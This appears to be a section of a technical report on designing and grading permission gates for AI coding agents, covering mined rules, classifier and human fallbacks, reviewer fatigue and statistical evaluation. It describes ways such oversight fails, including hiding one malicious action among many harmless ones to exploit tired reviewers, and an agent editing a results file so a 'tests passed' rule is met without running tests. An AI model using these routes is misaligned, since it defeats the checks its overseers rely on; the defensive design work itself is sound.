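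The way the rules work helps explain that failure. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), AgentTrust's default engine has 174 rules, all of them patterns over the action's text. The CARE tests described earlier showed that text patterns can be much weaker than rules that use parsed commands and resolved paths. Several of Yang's own examples of twins also differ in ways that code could check. A metrics upload and a credential theft go to different hosts, and a query that reads 100 rows differs from one that sends a whole table to an outside program. A rule would need a proper parser to catch the second query, because an attacker could phrase it in many ways, but building that parser is an engineering problem.

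Yang is right that a rule testing only the text cannot tell two identical `kubectl get secret` commands apart. Facts from outside the text might distinguish them.

#### How far more context helps

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested this on tools that an agent might install. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants that kept the original descriptions. Hand-written rules and a language model each decided whether to reject a tool, first from its description and then with more evidence:

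| Evidence | Rules correct | Language model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 50% | 50% |
| + system calls made while running | 81% | 63% |
| + effects observed in a test environment | 88% | 88% |
| + analysis of the source code | 81% | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones, and the model rejected none. Both were right half the time, which matches the error floor if every description appears once with each label. Evidence about behaviour helped distinguish malicious tools from harmless ones with the same description, and with enough of it, the rules did as well as the model.

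With the source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones that had powerful functions. With only 16 tools, each one changes the result by six points, so the small drop in the last row means little. The rules never fully approved a harmless tool. At best, they admitted all eight with restrictions, which the scoring counted as correct.

For single actions, the most useful extra context is often where the data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has rules that track whether data is untrusted or contains a secret as it moves between steps. With a predicate that tracks secrets, the company could allow uploads of build files to an approved host but block uploads of credentials to the same host.

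Knowing whether data came from outside the conversation does not settle every case. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The payment then depends on outside data, as it would if an attacker had planted a different account number. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that look for such influence. Any single threshold on the influence score that flagged no legitimate actions missed most of the unauthorised ones. A rule for payments would have to check whether the account number came from an authorised source, as ToolFence does.

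Some conditions may not reduce to facts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the meaning of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context and that formal policy languages can't express it. A rule can still ask a model a narrow question, but the verdict then depends on a model again. Tiffany and colleagues give the model only the texts it has to compare, not the whole session, so an attacker has fewer opportunities to mislead it.

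Yang's results therefore show that text patterns transfer poorly to new kinds of actions, but they don't show that rules have reached their limit. Better predicates could probably decide some of the company's 700 actions, though writing them may take a lot of work. They still won't be able to detect what the user intended but didn't state.

### Which requirements can code check?

Hong and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, starting with written requirements and asking which of them code could enforce. Their overall figure of 74%, mentioned at the start, combines quite different results:

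| Agent's job | Requirements that code could enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Code could enforce 86% of the requirements in the first two sets, which people wrote, but only 60% of those in the medical set. Language models wrote the medical set because that benchmark had no safety policy of its own. The difference might come from the subject or from the way models write requirements.

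Some of these checks used extra information to tell apart allowed and forbidden calls that otherwise looked identical. For example, a call to cancel a ticket that contains only the ticket number looks the same whether or not the ticket belongs to the customer. Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID to the call so that code could compare it with the ticket's owner. They needed extra fields like this in 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. A coding agent's tools could require similar fields, such as one identifying the user's message that authorises a deletion. The gate would have to look up the message itself, because an agent could misquote it.

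Without the checks, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Once the checks were added, code rejected every call that would have broken one, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agents find an acceptable alternative.

The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fell into four kinds: how the agent should talk, not inventing information, following steps in a set order, and common sense. The first two mostly concern what an agent tells people, so they matter less to a gate for shell commands, but common sense matters a great deal. For example, one airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a stricter rule could require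 the customer's reply to be exactly the word "compensation". Code could check this stricter rule, but customers who asked in other words would get nothing.

These percentages could be much lower for a coding agent, whose job is open-ended, and they don't translate directly into coverage. The gate can block an action for breaking one requirement, but to allow it, the gate must check that the action meets every requirement that applies. If three requirements apply and code has an independent 74% chance of being able to check each one, it can check all three only 41% of the time. Written requirements may therefore yield many block rules and still leave most actions without a clear reason to allow them. The company's log is more useful for finding allow rules, because it contains thousands of routine actions that the classifier allowed.

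### Can a model tell which rules code can check?

A team with hundreds of uncovered actions might ask a language model which ones need a new coded predicate and which need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can make that distinction. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) labelled 832 conditions as "decidable", meaning a fixed procedure could settle them from stated facts, or as needing judgment. For example, "The company keeps logs for 24 months" is decidable, while "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgment.

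Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as decidable, while Llama classified 145 that way.

The result for agent rules is more relevant here. Rhodes used 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent, of which 49 were decidable and 24 needed judgment. All four models now made the same kind of mistake, and called many of the 24 decidable:

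| Model | Judgment conditions called decidable |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% |
| Claude Opus | 29% |

GPT-4o was the least cautious model here, though it had been the most cautious on legal text. Rhodes suggests that agent rules look mechanical because they mention named fields. One rule forbids the agent to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field, so a check that reads it would only confirm the agent's own account, even though the rule looks like a simple lookup.

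Requiring all four models to agree helped only modestly. All four labeled 41 conditions decidable, but seven of those needed judgment, for a precision of 83%. Labeling every condition decidable would have given a precision of 67%. More detailed instructions with worked examples did not change the rate of disagreement on the agent rules.

Rhodes then had a model write the check that each condition implied, and tested the check instead of relying on the models' opinions. A check passed if it read fields that the agent could not write, changed its answer when the relevant facts changed, gave the same answer when the record was reworded, and did more than pass the whole question to a model. The test admitted 20 conditions, three of which needed judgment, so its precision was 85%. This is hardly better than the unanimous vote, and the test found far fewer usable checks.

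The numbers are rough. Twenty of the 24 judgment conditions came from rules that the company graded with both code and a judge, and Rhodes counted all of these as needing judgment. If they counted as decidable instead, at most four of the 41 unanimous answers would be wrong. Two of the four models date from 2024, so current models may do better. But a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, classifying 92% of the judgment conditions as decidable.

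Such mistakes make a coverage gap look smaller than it is. If the company's coding agent may push only after the tests pass, a model might propose a predicate that looks for "all tests passed" in a results file. The new rule would cover hundreds of pushes, but an agent that can edit the file can satisfy the rule without running the tests. The gate should run the tests itself or read the result from a build server that the agent cannot change.

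## Combining the rules with a fallback

The rules leave 3,500 of the company's 10,000 logged actions undecided. For each of these, the gate can allow the action, block it, ask the classifier or ask a person. To compare the choices, suppose reviewers label the whole log and find 1,200 harmful actions and 8,800 harmless ones. The rules cover 400 of the harmful actions and 6,100 of the harmless ones, so the fallback has to handle the other 800 and 2,700:

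| Fallback | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions stopped | Prompts to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Block everything | 0 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Ask the classifier | 430 | 20 | 400 |
| Ask a person | 320 | 0 | 3,500 |

The classifier allows 350 of the harmful actions and sends 400 actions to a person, half of them harmful. The table assumes that people approve every harmless action and 40% of the harmful ones, which is about the rate in an experiment described below.

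### What each fallback costs

Allowing undecided actions is reasonable only if the block rules catch nearly everything harmful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses this default for four coded gates that check policy conditions, such as whether a cancellation is permitted. A call runs unless a gate rejects it, even if a gate crashes. A crash therefore can't stop legitimate work, but it silently turns off that gate's check. Claude Code users make a similar choice in 25% of interactive sessions, according to Anthropic, by starting in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Deny rules still apply in that mode, but nearly everything else is allowed.

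Running the classifier takes time and computing power. At the 3.3 seconds per command that Wu and colleagues measured, judging the 3,500 undecided actions would take about 3.2 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for the whole log. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports larger savings for a system that looks for access-control violations in web requests. On a 55-request test, its combination of rules and a model made about 3.9 model calls per run and cost $0.003, compared with 32.7 calls and $0.029 for a single model agent. The combination was as accurate as a multi-agent version that made 65 calls.

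A classifier also tends to be less accurate as a fallback than it is overall, because the actions the rules leave undecided include most of those it was unsure about. In the example, it allows 25% of the harmful actions that the rules cover and 44% of those they leave undecided.

People make mistakes too. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered prompts one by one approved 96 of 238 actions (40%) that went beyond the task. Participants who wrote a policy beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach, though only 16 people in the initial sample wrote one. Each participant saw only seven such actions, so someone facing thousands of prompts would probably miss more.

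*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires, using 125 labelled agent actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 prompts, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt until reliability reaches 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the gate sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, and never when it sent 26%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, so they aren't evidence of how quickly real reviewers tire.

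Some evidence suggests that real reviewers become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Reviewing a code change takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the effect on prompts could be larger or smaller.

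Unclear prompts are another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. When the rules leave an action undecided, the prompt should list the files and hosts the action would affect, if code can work them out.

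The company should also be careful about using these approvals as labels for new rules. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Rules mined from such approvals would permanently allow actions that people had approved out of habit.

### LEANGUARD: blocking what the gate cannot model

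*LEANGUARD* blocks tool calls by default. It checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and allows the call only if a rule permits it, all requirements hold and the evaluation produces no error. It also blocks any call whose effects it can't determine.

This happened 5,792 times when five Qwen models ran tasks from DTap, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Almost half of the blocked calls (2,728) were general shell commands, whose possible effects are too varied for LEANGUARD's model. These came from a group of only 186 test cases, with about three blocked commands per run. Another 835 blocked calls were stock orders without a price, so the gate couldn't calculate their cost.

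The share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, but mostly for a different reason. The agents had permission to read data and none to change it, so any task that required a change was likely to fail. The paper examines 1,918 runs of harmless tasks that succeeded without the gate and failed with it, and classifies them by the gate's first intervention:

| First intervention | Failed runs |
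|---|---|
| Blocked the registration of a patient | 992 |
| Blocked a change that the agent had no permission to make | 810 |
| Blocked a call whose effect it could not model | 67 |
| Blocked a call because of another error | 36 |
| None | 13 |

Unmodelled effects were the first obstacle in only 3.5% of these runs. This probably understates the problem, because a run that had already failed for lack of permission might have run into a blocked shell command later. The tests also left out DTap's coding tasks. A coding agent that had permission to edit files but could not run most shell commands would be of little use.

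Blocking does less harm when the agent can easily correct the call. On customer-service tasks, LEANGUARD sometimes returned the failed rule and a hint. Compared with a bare refusal, this cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. For `rm -rf "$OUT"`, the company's gate could block the command and return a request to name the folder, which the agent can usually do in one more call.

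The company can use different fallbacks for different actions. It could block commands that the agent can easily rewrite, ask a person about irreversible actions that depend on what the user wanted, and send the rest to the classifier. When rules conflict, the safest option is to block the action or ask a person until someone fixes the rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which deny rules run first, then allow rules, and a person decides the remaining cases.

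### Rule sets that never abstain

A fallback is useful only if the rules leave something undecided. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, found that common ways of mining rules often leave nothing undecided. They study policies about which employees may use which documents or work orders, and their tests involve no AI agents. They call a request *covered* if the matching rules agree, and divide the requests left for a fallback into a *gap* region (no rule matches) and a *conflict* region (matching rules disagree).

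A mined access-control policy usually consists of permit rules and a default that denies every other request, so it never abstains. Some miners also learn deny rules, but they add a default and a priority order that decide all remaining requests. RIPPER's default class has the same effect.

Ignoring the default can leave most requests undecided. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati ran a typical rule miner on four policies, and its permit rules worked well on three of them, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.93. When they treated unmatched requests as undecided, the same rules covered less than 5% of requests and could only permit. On the fourth policy, the miner found only one rule.

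They then mined permit and deny rules together, ranked all the candidates and kept the best 100, 300 or 1,000. With four policies and three limits, this gave 12 settings for each way of ranking:

| Ranking of candidates | Settings where only one verdict remained |
|---|---|
| Support | 12 of 12 |
| Purity, with ties going to higher support | 12 of 12 |
| Purity, with ties going to lower support | 5 of 12 |
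| Lift (purity relative to how common the verdict is) | 3 of 12 |
| Separate ranking for each verdict, then alternating | 0 of 12 |

The two most common rankings, by support and by purity, failed in all 24 settings, leaving only deny rules. These policies permit only 2% to 5.5% of possible requests, so deny rules match far more requests than permit rules do. The median support of the deny candidates was 3.3 to 72.7 times that of the permit candidates, so ranking by support selected only deny rules. Ranking by purity gave the same result because many deny rules had a purity of 100% and support broke the ties.

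In the company's log, allow is the more common verdict, so the same method would probably leave only allow rules. With no block rules to conflict with it, an overly broad rule such as "allow pushes the user requested" would let through a force-push to main that should have gone to the fallback. The company avoids this by setting separate thresholds for each verdict and not limiting the number of rules. A team that needs a limit should rank allow and block rules separately.

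### How wrong labels defeat strict thresholds

A strict purity threshold can also remove correct rules. Suppose a rule is always right, but a share ε of the log's labels is wrong, scattered at random. The rule will disagree with those labels, so its expected purity is only

1 − ε

If the threshold is above 1 − ε, a larger log makes a correct rule less likely to pass because the rule's measured purity gets closer to 1 − ε. With 15% of labels wrong and a threshold of 90%, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati calculate that a correct rule with 36 matches has a 19% chance of passing. The chance falls to 2.5% with 200 matches and about two in a million with 1,000. The correct rules that pass are mostly those with few matches and, by chance, fewer wrong labels than average.

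This could affect the company's block rules, even though only 1% of its 8,000 kept labels are wrong. The classifier confidently blocked 432 harmful actions and confidently allowed 72, so one in seven harmful actions has the wrong label. If those errors were spread evenly, a perfect block rule would have an expected purity of 86%, well below the company's threshold of 95%. It would have about a 20% chance of passing with 20 matches and only a 2% chance with 60. Allow rules would hardly be affected, because very few harmless actions have the wrong label.

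The effect is weaker when errors cluster. In one test with 400 correct rules, 7% passed the 90% threshold when errors were scattered. Up to 73% passed when errors were concentrated among particular groups of users, because many rules then matched few wrong labels. The company's best solution is to have people label the actions matched by promising block rules that narrowly fail. Lowering the threshold without this check would let in bad rules along with good ones.

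### Deny rules that people write

Teams often add handwritten deny rules that run before everything else, and these can be wrong too. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested such rules, based on the written descriptions of five public access policies. One author wrote one set, and three Claude models each wrote another without seeing the formal rules. A deny rule was *unsound* if it blocked any request that the full policy permits. They checked every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, so they could not miss a rare exception.

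Even rules that faithfully copied an explicit restriction were often unsound. Those written by the author were unsound in 16 of 23 cases (70%), and those written by the models in 63 of 109 (58%). In one description, only the sales department may send, view or search invoices, but another rule lets auditors view them. The word "only" applied to one part of the policy, but the deny rule applied it everywhere. Other rules in the policy permitted 97% of the requests that the unsound deny rules wrongly blocked. Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, so these percentages may not be typical.

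The damage can be large and hard to notice. On the document-sharing policy E-Document, a trained classifier wrongly permitted 30% of forbidden requests and refused 6% of legitimate ones. Adding the author's unchecked deny rules cut false permits to 8% but raised wrongful refusals to 54%. Adding only the sound rules cut false permits to 28% and left wrongful refusals at 6%. Twelve of the models' 113 rules had the opposite fault of matching no requests, so they were sound but had no effect.

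The company can't repeat this test for every possible command, but it can run each handwritten block rule over the log and have someone read the allowed actions that the rule would have blocked. A rule that matches nothing also needs checking, though it may guard against a rare attack that hasn't happened yet.

### When rules change the error rate

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also derive a simple formula for how rules affect errors. Compare a gate where the classifier decides every action with one where the rules decide the covered actions and the same classifier decides the rest. Let c be the share of actions that the rules cover. On those actions, let r be the rules' error rate and k the classifier's. Let u be the classifier's error rate on the uncovered actions. The two gates then have these error rates:

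- classifier alone = c × k + (1 − c) × u
- rules and classifier = c × r + (1 − c) × u

The uncovered part is the same in both, so subtracting the first line from the second gives

change in error = c × (r − k)

If the rules imitate the classifier perfectly, r equals k and the change is zero, so the rules save time and computing but leave every mistake in place. More generally, rules that disagree with the classifier on 100 actions can't add or remove more than 100 mistakes.

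False permits and false blocks need separate calculations, because only harmful actions can produce false permits and only harmless ones can produce false blocks. Suppose the reviewers' labels give these results for the company's covered actions:

| | False permits | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered (c) | 400 of 1,200 harmful, 33.3% | 6,100 of 8,800 harmless, 69.3% |
| Rule errors (r) | 120 of 400, 30.0% | 8 of 6,100, 0.13% |
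| Classifier errors (k) | 100 of 400, 25.0% | 30 of 6,100, 0.49% |
| Change, c × (r − k) | +1.7 points | −0.25 points |

The rules allow 20 more harmful actions and block 22 fewer harmless ones. The total error count hides this change because it only falls from 130 to 128. Using the overall coverage of 65% for both calculations would overstate the rise in false permits by almost a factor of two.

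The formula also shows why a classifier upgrade can make old rules harmful. If a new classifier allowed only 50 of the 400 covered harmful actions, the rules would still allow 120. Keeping them would add 70 false permits, or 5.8 percentage points, compared with using the new classifier alone. The company should therefore compare its rules with each new classifier before keeping them.

In tests on E-Document, the rules made by alternating verdicts reduced both kinds of error. They covered 74% of legitimate requests and wrongly refused 1.1% of those, compared with 4.4% for the classifier on the same requests. The formula gives a 2.5-point fall in the overall rate of false refusals, which matches the measured drop from 5.8% to 3.3%. False permits fell from 30.3% to 28.8%.

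These gains did not hold in every test. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had deliberately made 15% of the training labels wrong, and the rules helped partly because they averaged out some of that noise. With clean labels, the rules produced slightly more false permits than the classifier on the requests they covered. The same happened in three of four versions of the classifier, including both versions with a tuned decision threshold. On Workforce, a policy about work orders, the rules reduced false permits but increased wrongful refusals.

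Reporting only one kind of error can make a useless rule set look good. On E-Document, the deny-only rules produced no false permits, compared with 30% for the classifier, but they refused every legitimate request they covered. An allow-only rule set for agents would likewise produce no false blocks.

Neither error rate includes the burden of asking a person. On an access policy that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati wrote for testing, one gate refused almost no legitimate requests but sent 76% of them for review. Among gates that kept false permits to 2% or less, those that abstained when unsure did best if a review was counted as less than about a fifth as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a review was counted as worse than that, a gate that combined rules, a classifier and deny rules, and never asked anyone, did better. A permission prompt may take only a few seconds to answer, but an agent that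 waits overnight for a reply can lose hours of work.

### Do rules and classifiers miss the same actions?

So far, either a rule or the classifier has decided each action. A gate can also run both and block the action if either flags it. This works best if the two make different mistakes. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested whether they do by running AgentTrust's text-pattern rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

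If two checks make independent mistakes, the chance that both miss a harmful action is the product of their individual miss rates. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and judges based on Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5%:

| Pair | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7.9 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.2 | 29 |

Other pairs followed the same pattern. The median correlation between misses was 0.00 for a rule layer and a judge, and 0.34 for two judges. Yang also expresses each result as an equivalent number of independent checks:

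n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

This gives 2.06 independent checks for the rules with Opus and 1.32 for Haiku with Opus, so the second judge added about a third of a check. These figures count a verdict of "review" as a catch; counting it as a miss gives 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules with a judge and 1.2 to 1.4 for two judges. Using a judge from another company made little difference, because DeepSeek's misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as those judges' misses overlapped with one another.

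Yang formally tested whether the rules and judges fail independently and could not establish that they do. On risky shell snippets from another team, the rules and judges shared more of their misses, about halfway between independence and complete overlap. None of the tests included an attacker who knew the rules and adapted to them. Independence is also of limited use if a check is weak, and the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in the 189-action set described earlier.

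Improving the rules did not necessarily improve the combination. All four judges already caught every additional harmful action that Yang's cloud rules caught in that set. By contrast, when Yang added a judge to the first version of AgentTrust to check every action the rules did not block, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but false blocks rose from 2.1% to 4.8%.

Extracted rules probably won't provide the same protection. They tend to repeat the judge's mistakes, as with `git clean -fdx`, so running them alongside the judge adds little. This is an inference, because Yang tested only rules that do not use a model's output.

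If rules mined from the Opus judge covered all 1,119 actions and agreed with it on 99% of them, they would disagree on about 11. Even if every disagreement caught a harmful action that Opus had missed, the rules and Opus together would still miss about 48 of the 59 that Opus misses alone, compared with seven for Yang's rules and Opus together. Extracted rules could be more independent of the judge if people corrected the labels, or if the predicates included facts that the judge wasn't given, such as whether git tracks a file.

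When an extracted rule in the company's gate allows an action, the action runs without reaching the classifier, so there is no second check even if the classifier would have blocked it. Handwritten block rules are more useful as a second check, provided someone has tested them for soundness. If they run before the extracted allow rules, they can stop harmful actions that both the classifier and the extracted rules would have allowed.

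## Grading the rules on held-out actions

The error counts so far come from the log that produced the rules. A mining program keeps any rule that fits its log, even by coincidence, so those counts are probably too low. Grading the rules fairly requires held-out actions with reviewed labels.

### Keeping near-copies apart

Coding agents repeat themselves. An agent fixing a failing test may run `npm test` twenty times in an hour, and a random split would put some of those runs in the mining data and some in the test data. Splitting in three ways prevents this:

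- **By session.** All actions from one session stay together, because they share a user, a request and often a mistake.
- **By time.** The test actions come from later weeks than the mining data, as they will when the rules are in use.
- **By command family.** A family is a group of actions that serve the same kind of task, such as everything that cleans up a repository. A whole family goes to one side.

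The family split can't apply to everything. If the company removed every test run from the mining data, no rule could allow test runs, and coverage would fall for a reason unrelated to the quality of the rules. Two separate evaluations work better. The main one uses later sessions with their natural mix of commands. The second uses families that the miner never received, and shows how the rules handle unfamiliar actions. Ideally the rules abstain on most of these actions, so someone should read every one the rules allow.

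The company also needs different data for each job:

| Data | Use | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The log of 10,000 actions | Mining rules | The classifier's |
| 1,300 verdicts from the following week | Setting thresholds | Reviewers' |
| A sample from the week after that | Repairing and choosing rules | Reviewers' |
| 10,000 actions from a later month | Final grade | Reviewers', for a sample |

AutoSpec's robot test apparently included training traces, and one of AgentTrust's test sets has a similar problem. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, whenever a case in that set exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the case in the set. The current rules miss 6.1% of the harmful actions in that set, but 52.9% of those in the set that nobody used to improve the rules. Some of that gap comes from a difference in subject matter, since the second set is about cloud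 services.

### Labelling without the verdicts

Reviewers should see the action, the user's request and the relevant files, but not the rules' verdict, the classifier's verdict or its confidence score. A reviewer who knows that the classifier allowed a command with 0.98 confidence will probably look less hard for a problem. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, and "cannot tell" should be a permitted label.

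AgentTrust dropped 31 of the 224 cases in its cloud test set because reviewers disagreed on them. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it left the set with clearer cases than real traffic. A third reviewer could settle such cases instead, and the report could give the results with and without them.

A language model can label far more actions than people can, but its mistakes then enter the grade. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends correcting for them with a small human-labelled sample, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

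corrected rate = model's rate on all actions + (people's rate − model's rate) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 1.0% of all allowed actions harmful. In a random sample of 500 of these actions, it labels five harmful and people label ten. The corrected rate is 1.0% + (2.0% − 1.0%), or 2.0%. The correction is still needed when the model and people agree closely. Arawjo found that for many numerical agreement measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

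### What the report should contain

Rule-extraction researchers have long used most of the measures a gate needs. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists fidelity, correctness and completeness (also called coverage). A gate also needs separate figures for false permits and false blocks, both for each rule and for the whole set.

Each rate needs a stated denominator. The company's rules allowed 120 harmful actions, which was 30% of the harmful actions they covered but only 1.9% of the 6,212 actions they allowed. The second figure is within the company's limit of 2%, but a manager who read only that figure would not know what share of the harmful actions the rules had allowed.

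The report should also separate the actions on which the classifier was unsure. Suppose the 128 errors in the log divide like this:

| Covered actions | Matches | Rule errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confident | 6,000 | 78 | 1.3% |
| Classifier unsure | 500 | 50 | 10.0% |
| All | 6,500 | 128 | 2.0% |

The rules are wrong one time in ten in one group of actions, which the total doesn't show. If one or two rules cause most of the 50 errors, adding a condition to those rules may fix them.

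### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

Labelling is slow, so a team may want to label only the actions on which the rules and the classifier disagree. Suppose they disagree on 58 of the 6,500 covered actions, and the rules are wrong in 28 of those cases. Suppose also that the rules and the classifier make the same mistake on 100 other actions. Reviewers who labelled only the disagreements would miss these and report 28 errors (0.4%) instead of 128 (2.0%).

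The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns against rechecking only the cases on which two tests disagree, a practice it calls discrepant resolution. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test of the other nine patients supports the new test in eight cases. If analysts correct the older test's results using the definitive test, agreement appears to rise to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree. The new test is right for 96.4% of all patients, and it misses 7 of the 51 who have the condition.

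FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a later review, reports that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. To avoid this bias, the company could label all 58 disagreements and a random 400 of the 6,442 agreements. It would expect to find about six shared errors among those 400, and multiplying by 6,442/400 gives an estimate of 97, close to the true 100.

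### How much a clean record proves

A rule that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial error rate. The upper bound that the company used to set its confidence thresholds, known as the exact binomial bound, shows how high that rate could plausibly be. For n matches with no errors, the 95% upper bound U has a short formula:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Matches | Errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
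|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |
| 149 | 0 | just under 2% |
| 299 | 0 | just under 1% |
| 473 | 1 | just under 1% |

If a rule matches 40 held-out actions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 matches with no errors, or 473 with one. Ravindran and Deochake report that their rules correctly classified all 20 scenarios in a runtime test, which is consistent with a true error rate as high as 13.9%.

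The bound in the table is one-sided. Statistical software usually prints a two-sided 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose upper end for 40 matches with no errors is 8.8%. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution fails here because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no errors, which wrongly implies that the rule is certain to be perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample from itself, also gives a zero-width interval, because if the original sample has no errors, neither does any redrawn one. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items.

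These figures assume that the matches are independent. If the 40 matches came from eight sessions, and the rule was always entirely right or entirely wrong within a session, there would be only eight independent observations and the bound would be 31%. Real sessions fall between these two extremes, so the report should give the number of sessions next to the number of matches.

An allow rule needs 149 clean matches to meet the company's 2% limit, and a block rule needs 59 to meet its 5% limit. The miner accepted allow rules with a support of only 60, and many of these won't get 149 matches in a month of similar traffic. The company can wait for more matches, or grade several similar rules together and accept that it might miss a bad rule among them.

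### Choosing among many candidates

Testing many rules and keeping the ones that pass makes the results look better than they are. Suppose a miner proposes 200 rules, each with a true error rate of 10%, and the company keeps any rule that is right on 20 test matches. The chance that a given rule passes is

0.9²⁰ = 12.2%

so about 24 of the 200 will pass. Together they have 480 test matches and no errors, but their true error rate is still 10%. On 480 fresh matches they would make about 48 errors.

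Fresh data solves most of the problem. If the company tests the 24 surviving rules on another 20 matches each, only about three will pass again. The company therefore needs to grade rules on different actions from the ones it used to choose them. The alternative is to demand stronger evidence from the start. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates, which gives 0.025% for each of 200 rules. Showing that a rule's error rate is below 5% then takes 162 matches without an error instead of 59.

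The same effect applies to whole rule sets. A team that grades a set, dislikes the result, edits the rules and grades them again on the same actions is using its final test to choose between versions of the rules. As one safeguard, the team can record a hash of the test file before grading. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can prove that nobody changed the test. But only a ban on repeated grading will keep the test from becoming part of development.

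### Finding enough harmful actions

Harmful actions are usually rare, so a random sample may contain too few to measure false permits. The company can sample risky groups more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the rules allow 6,200 actions in the later month, and reviewers label 700 of them:

| Group | Allowed by the rules | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Weight | Estimated harmful |
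|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, pushes and outgoing data | 600 | 300 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Everything else | 5,600 | 400 | 2 | 14 | 28 |

The weight is the number of actions that each labelled action represents. The weighted estimate is 118 false permits, or 1.9% of the allowed actions. The unweighted rate is 47 in 700, or 6.7%. This design cuts the standard error by about 30% compared with a simple random sample of 700. The estimate for the second row is weak because it depends on two actions. The exact upper bound for two errors in 400 is 1.6%, so there could plausibly be about 88 false permits in that group.

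If real traffic contains hardly any harmful actions of a certain kind, people can write test cases for it. These can show whether the rules stop that kind of harm, but not how often it occurs, so the report should keep them separate from the traffic sample.

The mix of harmful and harmless actions also affects a rule's purity. In the company's log, the rules blocked 280 harmful actions and eight harmless ones, so 97% of their blocks were right. If harmful actions were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the rules would block 28 harmful actions and the same eight harmless ones, and only 78% of their blocks would be right. Purity measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor estimate of purity at a gate where almost all actions are harmless.

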